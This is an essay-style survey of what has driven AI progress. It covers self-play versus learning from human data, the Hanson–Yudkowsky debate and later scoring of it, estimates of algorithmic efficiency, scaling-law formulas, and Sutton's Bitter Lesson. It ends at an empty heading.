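DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues (2019) report that it first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then practised for 44 days against a league of other versions of itself and rose above 99.8%. During this practice, it still received rewards for following strategies sampled from human games and penalties for straying too far from its imitation of people. Versions trained without human data did far worse, and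 the researchers considered the data critical.

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a game between teams of five, without using any human games, according to Christopher Berner and colleagues (2019). It started from random parameters and trained for ten months, during which OpenAI says it played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

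| System | Recorded human games | Other help from people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | none | rules, board symmetries, search procedure |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 | league design, limits on speed of play |
| OpenAI Five | none | rewards for partial progress, scripted purchases, 17 of 117 heroes |

OpenAI Five shows that human examples are not essential even in a complicated game, but people helped it in other ways. Researchers who knew Dota decided how much reward to give for things like collecting gold or destroying a tower, so the program did not have to discover their value from wins and losses alone. People also wrote scripts that chose which items to buy. AlphaStar had to learn long sequences of building and training troops that help only much later, and random play almost never finds these sequences. Learners seem to need examples more when they get less feedback along the way.

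### Practice that starts from text

In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can check the result. Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI would soon learn mostly from its own actions. They pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker.

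Andrew Zhao and colleagues came closer to AlphaGo Zero in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Their model made up its own programming puzzles and solved them, and a computer checked the answers by running the code. The model did better overall on mathematics and programming tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. But "zero" referred only to the practice problems, since the model had already learned from trillions of tokens, including a great deal of human code and mathematics.

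Researchers disagree about how much such practice adds. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models often solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that practice had mainly made the trained models more likely to use abilities they already had. The finding came from fairly short training runs. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that later systems can go beyond anything in their training text, although OpenAI has not said enough to show how much of this came from practice.

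### Sutton against imitation

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end. His 2019 essay had argued that general methods which use more computing beat methods built on human knowledge, and many people saw language models as its best example. Sutton disagreed because the models get so much of their knowledge from people. He made several objections:

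- A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which isn't the same as predicting what will happen in the world.
- It has no real goal. Without one, nothing makes one action better than another, so it can't find out from experience whether it did the right thing.
- It doesn't keep learning once people are using it, as every animal does.

He expected systems that learn continually from experience to overtake language models, as AlphaGo Zero had overtaken programs that began with human games.

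Patel replied that imitation and experience can be two stages of the same process. He pointed out that AlphaGo started by learning from human games and still became superhuman, so imitation wouldn't be a dead end even if a better method could do without it. Karpathy replied, much as Zador had argued, that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has prepared their brains. He saw training on text as a crude substitute for evolution.

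Sutton's first objection fits the initial phase of training well, but the whole process less and less. A model that gets a reward when its program passes the tests is learning from the consequences of its own actions, and it has a goal, at least during training. His objection about continual learning is stronger, because most models' parameters are still fixed after release. His prediction is unresolved. As of late 2026, every system with a serious claim to general intelligence had begun its training on human text.

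### What a civilization's text supplies

Simple methods have therefore produced today's abilities only when trained on people's accumulated writing. Anyone who claimed in the 1980s that a simple learner could absorb most of what people know from what they had written has been proved right, but the claim that a machine could learn it from raw experience, given enough computing power, is still unproven.

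Some dependence on human knowledge is unavoidable. Self-play could not reveal when Napoleon died or what the word "barn" means, because such facts don't follow from any rules. People also learn such facts from others, and a person who grew up without anyone else's knowledge would not get far in mathematics.

Mathematics is a better place to test whether the remaining dependence on people is necessary, since its axioms could serve as the rules of the game. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, points out that a computer can easily generate endless true theorems from a set of axioms, and that the question is which ones mathematicians would find interesting. Lenat had the same difficulty with AM. Go doesn't have this problem, because every game ends with a winner. Human text gives a model examples of which questions people thought worth asking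 and how they answered them. A program that reached research-level mathematics with only axioms and a proof checker would show that it can do without those examples.

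## A few great insights or many small improvements

Lenat thought machines lacked knowledge, Moravec thought they lacked speed, and John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought they mainly lacked ideas. Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that AI was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, faster computers would not help much until somebody had those ideas, and after that an ordinary computer would be enough.

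### McCarthy's missing ideas

McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, as chess programs did, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. Go programs were still very bad. McCarthy thought this was because people divide a Go board into smaller battles, analyse each one and then consider how they interact, and nobody had worked out how to program this. AlphaGo Zero later mastered the game, although its designers had not programmed that method either.

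McCarthy thought nobody could say when the missing ideas would arrive, because nobody could say what they were. In a set of lecture slides, he put human-level AI at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also said that computers 1,000 times faster, more facts of the same kind in Cyc, or bigger neural networks would not be enough.

A 1970s laboratory computer running at 1 MIPS would take most of a day to produce one token with GLM-5, and about 200 billion years to train it. This doesn't refute McCarthy, because one slow program doesn't prove that a fast one is impossible. His answer about bigger neural networks looks weaker, since size turned out to be a large part of the solution.

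### Ten insights or thousands

The online debate in which Hanson defended Cyc was mainly about whether a single AI project could improve its own program so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. The number of missing insights mattered because a small team might have ten great ideas but could hardly have thousands. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints Hanson and Yudkowsky's posts from 2008 and a transcript of their live debate in 2011.

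Yudkowsky put the number of insights at about ten, of which perhaps only one or two were really important. He also suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, though he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". If the estimate was right, the world already had far more hardware than it needed, and whoever found the right program could make a sudden jump.

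Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

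Hanson accepted that a few insights matter far more than the rest, but he thought that AI mostly advanced when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously". He also expected AI designs to converge, as car designs had, which would let developers share improvements easily. Given the variety of AI designs in 2008, Yudkowsky expected most improvements to stay with whoever made them.

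### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a LessWrong writer known as 1a3orn went through the book's 700 pages for predictions that could by then be checked against events. 1a3orn judged them by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | no | yes | clearly Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or a scanned human brain running on a computer? | AI | the brain, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
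| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | no | yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | rarely | yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on ideas or on hardware? | ideas | hardware and knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | not much | yes | unclear |
| Does AI need a few insights or many? | about ten | thousands, mostly small | depends on the reading |

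1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

1a3orn pointed out that people can average the parameters of two related image generators and get a working blend. Several commenters objected that this requires both networks to have started from the same early training, and that companies mostly retrain their systems instead of reusing old ones. The conclusion about sharing methods is safer. Nearly every developer now uses transformers, so a better attention mechanism can help with speech and pictures as well as text.

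Another objection was that researchers' time had held AI back more than hardware. One commenter argued that if hardware were decisive, the organisations with the most cash would control the best models, whereas in 2023 any technology company with the right experts could get close. That argument is weaker now that the leading companies also own enormous computers. Yudkowsky himself had said that AI research relied on huge amounts of computing because of researchers' cognitive limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. His claim, like McCarthy's about old computers, is very hard to test.

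The argument about simple designs was partly about who had said what. Yudkowsky later claimed that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3 should exist. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a special car-design area in their brains. 1a3orn searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and did not find this argument, but the book does contain a related one. In it, Yudkowsky rejected a future of many specialised AIs that could match a person only by working together, which he compared to an economy that can make toasters but nothing else. He correctly predicted that capable systems would be broad, but this was not a prediction that their design would be simple. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to right about generality, though he remembers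 his case as stronger than it was.

Yudkowsky also described a course of events that would count against his view "to some degree". Programmers with only partial insight would build a mind that did many things well but could not improve itself. It would already use so much hardware, or gain so little from more, that a hundredfold increase would not set off runaway improvement. The programmers would then push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. This is close to how language models developed from GPT-2 onwards.

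### What researchers added after backpropagation

Backpropagation had worked since 1986, but mostly in networks with few layers, and one of the missing pieces was a way to train deeper ones. Early units used an S-shaped curve to keep their output between 0 and 1, and the slope of that curve is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope at each layer. Ignoring the connection strengths, ten layers shrink the gradient to less than a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰), so the first layers hardly learn. A unit that sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged has a slope of 1 whenever it is active, which avoids this shrinkage.

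The table lists the main improvements that followed, many of them just as modest.

| Year | Improvement | Problem it dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | a network had to learn the same shape separately at every place in a picture |
| 1997 | LSTM | recurrent networks could not learn from events many steps earlier |
| 2009–12 | training on graphics cards | large networks took too long to train |
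| 2010–11 | units that set negative numbers to zero | gradients shrank on their way back |
| 2010–15 | better random starting values | signals grew or faded from layer to layer |
| 2012 | dropout, which switches off random units in training | networks memorised small training sets |
| 2014 | attention | translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one vector |
| 2014 | Adam | a single step size suited some parameters badly |
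| 2015 | residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | very deep networks did worse than shallower ones |
| 2015–16 | normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers | training was slow and unstable |
| 2017 | transformer | recurrent networks read text one token at a time |
| 2017 | large mixture-of-experts layers | every token had to use every parameter |
| 2019–24 | compact forms of attention | long texts filled the memory |
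| 2022 | Chinchilla rule | models were too big for the amount of text they read |
| 2022 | FlashAttention | GPUs spent too long moving numbers in and out of memory |
| 2024 | large-scale training with checkable rewards | predicting text did not teach models to reach correct answers |

The Chinchilla rule corrected a mistake that had wasted compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended that developers use most of their extra compute to train a larger model. GPT-3 was accordingly trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, and it trained its Chinchilla model on twenty tokens per parameter.

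Hanson agreed with older researchers that new designs are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. The transformer fits this view well, since attention, residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward networks all existed before 2017. But a rearrangement can be a great insight if it makes a large enough difference.

### Measuring a better method

Researchers measure that difference as a compute-equivalent gain, for the same level of performance:

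gain = training compute the old method needs / training compute the new method needs

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. A gain of 2 means that a new method needs half as many operations as the old one. This is roughly the spread of gains that Hanson described. If the gains multiply, thirteen of the small ones would roughly equal one of the largest.

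Anson Ho and colleagues looked at the whole field in 2024. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their results, they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which gives:

yearly gain = 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from a yearly gain of 6.3 down to 1.8.

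Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two main ways to make such estimates. One is to pick a level of ability, plot the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast the line falls. But there are often only a few models to plot, and some lines imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold in a year. The other way is to fit a formula that relates ability to compute and date. This uses more of the data, but may assume, for example, that all companies have equally good methods at any given time.

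Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16× to 60× by plotting the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute. MIRI is the research institute that published the Hanson–Yudkowsky book.

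### Two big steps that needed big computers

A fast average rate could come from many small discoveries or a few large ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible by undoing a small transformer's improvements one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most single improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the complete modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, so the improvements partly overlap.

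The advantage over the LSTM rose to 29-fold when the researchers required a better level of performance, which takes more compute to reach. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at that scale |
|---|---|
| from the LSTM to the transformer | 352 |
| from the 2020 advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| all the other improvements they counted | 2.6 |
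| together | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, likewise found that the most important advances tended to depend on compute. This seems to support Yudkowsky's short list of insights but to count against his view of hardware. At the small scale of the experiments, all the known improvements together amount to less than a factor of 100, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

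The exact figures are uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the estimate depends on the trend holding across about five more powers of ten. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Even so, Ho and colleagues' estimate is only 6.5 times as large as this one.

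The result also shows that steady growth in measured efficiency is poor evidence for a steady stream of small insights. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute, and uses a mixture of experts, which makes it twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the company's efficiency would seem to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers, because nobody has discovered anything new.

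### Thousands of small choices about data

Hanson's many small improvements are easiest to see in better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it by about 57% a year, or roughly 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two factors.

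The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later collections drew on much more of the web, and some of their makers trained a separate program to pick out the text that would help most. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, similarly describes 2022 to 2024 as a time when models grew larger and data improved, but the core training methods hardly changed.

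Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible, because gradients explode and memory runs out as networks grow. Small experiments can't measure that benefit, and they may exaggerate the value of careful filtering, because a small model has little room for useless text.

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like method to overtake language models, comes to a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that the core learning method has improved by perhaps a factor of 10 since the transformer. As a check, he takes Karpathy's figures for the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with a recent version of nanochat. That is a fall of about 600-fold, which he divides up as follows:

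6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

The division is guesswork, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. But it shows that costs can fall sharply without a major new idea.

For the most capable models, more compute has recently mattered most. Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, according to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026). Their study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), reports that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 (about twelve doublings), while methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 (about three doublings). But developers' private methods varied widely, and the compute needed to reach a given ability differed by up to a factor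 of 61. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that improvements would stay with their inventors.

### Sending the methods or the machines back to 2008

One of 1a3orn's commenters suggested that researchers in 2008 might have got very far on their own computers if given today's methods, but might have needed many years to work out what to do with today's computers if given only those.

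The fastest supercomputer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed it could have done the training calculations for nanochat's $100 chatbot in 11 hours. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, would have taken nearly six months, and GPT-3 nearly ten years. So the commenter was probably right that the recipe for something like GPT-J would have led to a working model within a year or so, given the world's best machine or specially ordered chips. A desktop computer would have needed decades even for the $100 chatbot.

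Yudkowsky's desktop estimate, though, was only about running a mind. A good desktop in 2008 had about 4 gigabytes of memory, just enough for a model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each. One from 1996 had perhaps 32 megabytes, enough for about half of the smallest GPT-2. When another commenter pointed out that laptops could already run language models, 1a3orn replied that the small ones were far less capable than GPT-4 and could not keep learning. Small models have improved since, but nobody has fitted a human-level mind into 4 gigabytes, so there are still no measurements to support the estimate.

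1a3orn's best example of the opposite experiment was the network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012. It used convolution, backpropagation and units that set negative numbers to zero, all of which others had invented earlier. Graphics cards and mostly older methods were enough for a breakthrough in image recognition.

They would have achieved much less with language. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation holds, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations would do only about as well as a modern transformer trained with 4 × 10¹⁸, a tenth of the compute used to train nanochat's $100 chatbot.

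If researchers in 2008 had had today's computers, they would soon have moved on from the methods of the time. They could have tried more ideas and, most importantly, tried them at a scale where the good ones stand out. The error that the Chinchilla rule corrected made little difference in small models, and finding it took a long series of expensive training runs. Someone who tested a transformer on a desktop computer in 2008 would probably have seen a useful improvement in predicting text, but no sign that the same design would one day write software.

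## Extending measured improvement with more data and computing power

A researcher who can run only small experiments can run them at several sizes, plot the error, and extend the line to predict the error at larger sizes. Several groups tried versions of this approach between the early 1990s and 2010, so there was some evidence for the scale claim long before language models. But that evidence concerned narrow tasks and didn't show which method was worth scaling up.

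### Learning curves before 2010

In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, used the idea to save time at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They had a new network for reading handwritten digits, and training it on their full collection of 60,000 would take three weeks. They first trained it on smaller sets and fitted this formula:

test error = a + b / l^α

Here l is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited examples, and b and α determine how fast the rest shrinks. After runs on up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one when trained on all 60,000. When they did the full training, the measured error agreed well with the prediction. They noticed that α tended to be smaller for harder tasks, so error fell more slowly on those tasks.

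*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes an attempt to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before designing a better algorithm, Banko and Brill tried training existing ones on more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the right answers, so they could train on a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They compared four simple learners, one of which looked only at the words immediately before and after the one to be chosen. The accuracy of all four kept rising, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text. For "then" and "than", going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy from 96.2% to 98.8%, which removed two-thirds of the errors.

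In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira concluded from results like these that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" with less data. Google, where they worked, had released counts of short word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a million times as much as a standard collection from the 1960s. One of the paper's examples was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed an unwanted car or person from a photograph and filled the hole with part of another picture. It did poorly with thousands of pictures to choose from and quite well with millions.

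Evidence about the size of the model persuaded Andrew Ng. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared several ways of learning visual features, such as edges, from unlabelled pictures. A simple classifier then used the features to sort the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 test into ten categories. The team varied the number of features from 100 to 1,600, and every method generally did better with more. The best was k-means, a very simple method that groups similar image patches. It scored 77.9% with 1,600 features. With 4,000 it scored 79.6%, which beat every previously published result, including those of networks with two or three layers.

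Ng liked the idea that the brain has one learning rule, but in his letter *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* he names the graph of these results as his main reason for starting Google Brain. He also recalls Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, advising him around 2008 to invent algorithms instead of relying on scale. The same results could also be used to argue against deep learning. The blog post *NIPS 2010* (2010) called the paper "The Deep Learning Killer", presumably because a single layer had beaten deep networks.

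### A formula for language models

Ng's later team at Baidu found in 2017 that the error of deep networks fell along straight lines on logarithmic scales. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same for language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

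L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
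| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| corrected, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The corrected values give these results for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Model | Training compute | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| twice the parameters | 2 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 1.956 |
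| twice the parameters and tokens | 4 | 0.064 | 0.058 | 1.940 |
| twice the parameters, half the tokens | 1 | 0.064 | 0.097 | 1.978 |

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by less than 1%, which is like guessing among 7.1 equally likely tokens instead of 7.2. This removes 11% of the part of the loss that scale can reduce. Halving that part would take about seven times the parameters and seven times the tokens, or roughly 50 times the compute. The last row shows that a larger model can do slightly worse if it is trained on less text to offset the extra compute it needs.

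### Corrections and a forecast made in advance

For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this recommendation partly to how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which should fall gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so results taken before the schedule ended looked worse than they would have under a schedule of the right length. This made training on less text seem less effective than it was. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also very small, and the best balance seems to shift slightly as models grow.

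DeepMind's own fit needed correcting too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original values implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla, a figure its two other methods of analysis supported. The published margins of error were also too narrow; margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values agree with 20 tokens per parameter.

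The formula may not be the best one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which the effects of parameters and data depend on each other. When fitted to a limited selection of runs, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the original formula's. With a fuller set of runs, the two formulas did almost equally well.

The best evidence that such curves can be extended is a forecast registered in advance by Marin, an open project for training language models. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the smaller models used, reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. Marin made the forecast with 300 times less compute than the larger model's training run needed. The Bell Labs team had extended its curve only five-fold.

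Companies now often train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* was trained on about 36 tokens per parameter, and GLM-5 on about 700 for each parameter it uses at a time.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

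Training by reward follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped formula to the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, A the ceiling, C the compute and B the steepness of the curve. C_mid is the compute at which a model achieves half of the possible gain. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. Its developers would need to change something other than compute to go beyond 60%.

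*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fit the measured range almost perfectly, but they must eventually diverge because the straight line would pass 100%. Predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the measured compute, a much shorter extrapolation than Marin's 300-fold, and those for coding and planning were less reliable. For agents that learn games, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and settings follow power laws. The researchers used these power laws to plan a run that scored a record 54.0% on Craftax, a difficult survival game.

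A developer can also use more compute on each answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported that accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking. Such gains can require a lot of compute. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, o3's score rose by only about 1.6 percentage points per doubling of compute.

Another approach is to let the model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that the average result over a set of problems then improves along a power law, although the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially. A mixture of easy and hard problems can explain the difference. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt on half the problems and a 1% chance on the rest. On average, it solves 25.5% of all the problems with one attempt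 at each, 54.7% with ten and 81.7% with a hundred. A smooth curve may therefore depend on which problems the test-makers chose as well as on the model.

### Why the early evidence persuaded few people

General methods often lose to specialised ones in small tests. In this invented example, the specialised method's error starts at 20% and falls with the 0.05 power of scale, while the general method's starts at 60% and falls with the 0.15 power:

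| Scale | Specialised method's error | General method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 7.6% |

The two methods' curves cross at a scale of about 59,000. Nearly all researchers would choose the specialised method, because it does better at a scale of 1,000 and nobody could afford a larger test.

Cortes and colleagues warned in 1993 that the best method on a small dataset may not be the best on a larger one. In their graph, the best of three classifiers with 10,000 examples was no longer the best above 15,000. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles measured a larger reversal when they compared neural translation from English to Spanish with an older method based on tables of phrases. Trained on 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 on a standard scale of translation quality and the older one scored 16.4. With 386 million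 words, the neural system scored 31.1 and the older one 28.4. Researchers in the 1990s had little chance of seeing such a reversal, especially since many AI programs had run for decades at about one million instructions per second.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* focuses on these crossing curves, but Gwern also gives other reasons for the disbelief. When he became interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, he thought forecasts based on hardware resembled numerology, because no general algorithm existed that got better just by running on a bigger computer. Theorists had many universal methods, such as AIXI, but they were useless in practice. The claim was also hard to prove before somebody paid for a large experiment. By his account, cost was not the main obstacle by 2020, since GPT-3 used only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero. Google and DeepMind had the money and staff to build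 such a model, but he thought they lacked the conviction.

Even researchers who worked with large amounts of data disagreed about what it meant. The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), a blog post about the reaction to the Google article, remarks on the "vitriol" of one reply.

### Methods that grew and stalled

Gwern's account explains why people missed a method that worked, but someone who believed in scale in 2000 could easily have chosen one that failed. Banko and Brill found two such methods. Combining the votes of several learners helped when there was little text but lowered accuracy when there was the most. They also had ten copies of a learner label new text and kept the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million extra words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When they used one learner and kept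 all its labels, accuracy on "among" and "between" fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Counting word sequences went further before it stalled. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five, so even a trillion words of text leave out most of the sensible ones, and the counts for one phrase are little help in predicting a similar phrase. Halevy and colleagues at Google nevertheless advised researchers to rely on words and avoid learned abstractions that had no word of their own, because they thought these were hard to learn and likely to lose information. They were right that data was valuable but wrong to advise against such abstractions, which language models largely consist of.

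Ng's favourite graph would have misled anyone who thought k-means was the method to scale up. Going from 1,600 features to 4,000 cut the error from 22.1% to 20.4%. If every further 2.5-fold increase had cut the error by the same proportion, reaching 1% would have taken about 10¹⁵ times as many features. Deep networks had got below 1% by 2020. Two measurements are weak evidence for a trend, but they were enough to suggest that a single layer would not reach that level.

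Cyc is another example. Its builders added facts for about 40 years without producing the learner they expected. So the useful form of the scaling hypothesis is narrower than "bigger is better". Gwern's strong version applies only "once we find a scalable architecture", and the hard part was recognising one in advance. The Bell Labs approach could have helped, because measuring each method at several sizes shows both how large its error is and how quickly the error falls as size increases. But measurements over a short range can't show whether improvement stops beyond it, so people who backed neural networks in the 1990s still needed some luck or a good theoretical reason.

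### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton turned this history into advice in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers usually plan as if the available computing power will stay the same, which is nearly true over a single project.
2. Under that assumption, the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task.
3. Over a somewhat longer period, computing gets far cheaper. The built-in knowledge then stops helping and can get in the way.
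4. Search and learning can keep using the extra computing power, so methods based on them eventually win.

Sutton gave four examples. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search beat programs built around human strategy. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on many recordings beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

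The essay's examples relied more on built-in human knowledge than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue's designers gave it thousands of hand-chosen features for judging a position, and a grandmaster helped tune them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that convolutional networks also have built-in assumptions about pictures. Sutton could answer that these assumptions are much more general than a rule about what a cat looks like. But his lesson then depends on how general an assumption has to be, and the essay gives no way to measure generality.

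Researchers have since tried to test the lesson more systematically. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and estimated that computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement. In reinforcement learning, Michal Nauman and colleagues (2024) found that general techniques for stabilising neural networks often helped more than techniques designed for the field. Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins (2024) used language models to rate twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, and found that the field had largely adopted Sutton's principles. This result shows what researchers came to prefer, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of how well methods perform.

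None of these studies took a random sample of general methods from a given year, such as 1990, and counted how many improved with scale. Without such a count, the evidence supports the lesson better as a warning against relying on hand-built knowledge than as a way to pick the method that will replace it.

### From a loss to an ability

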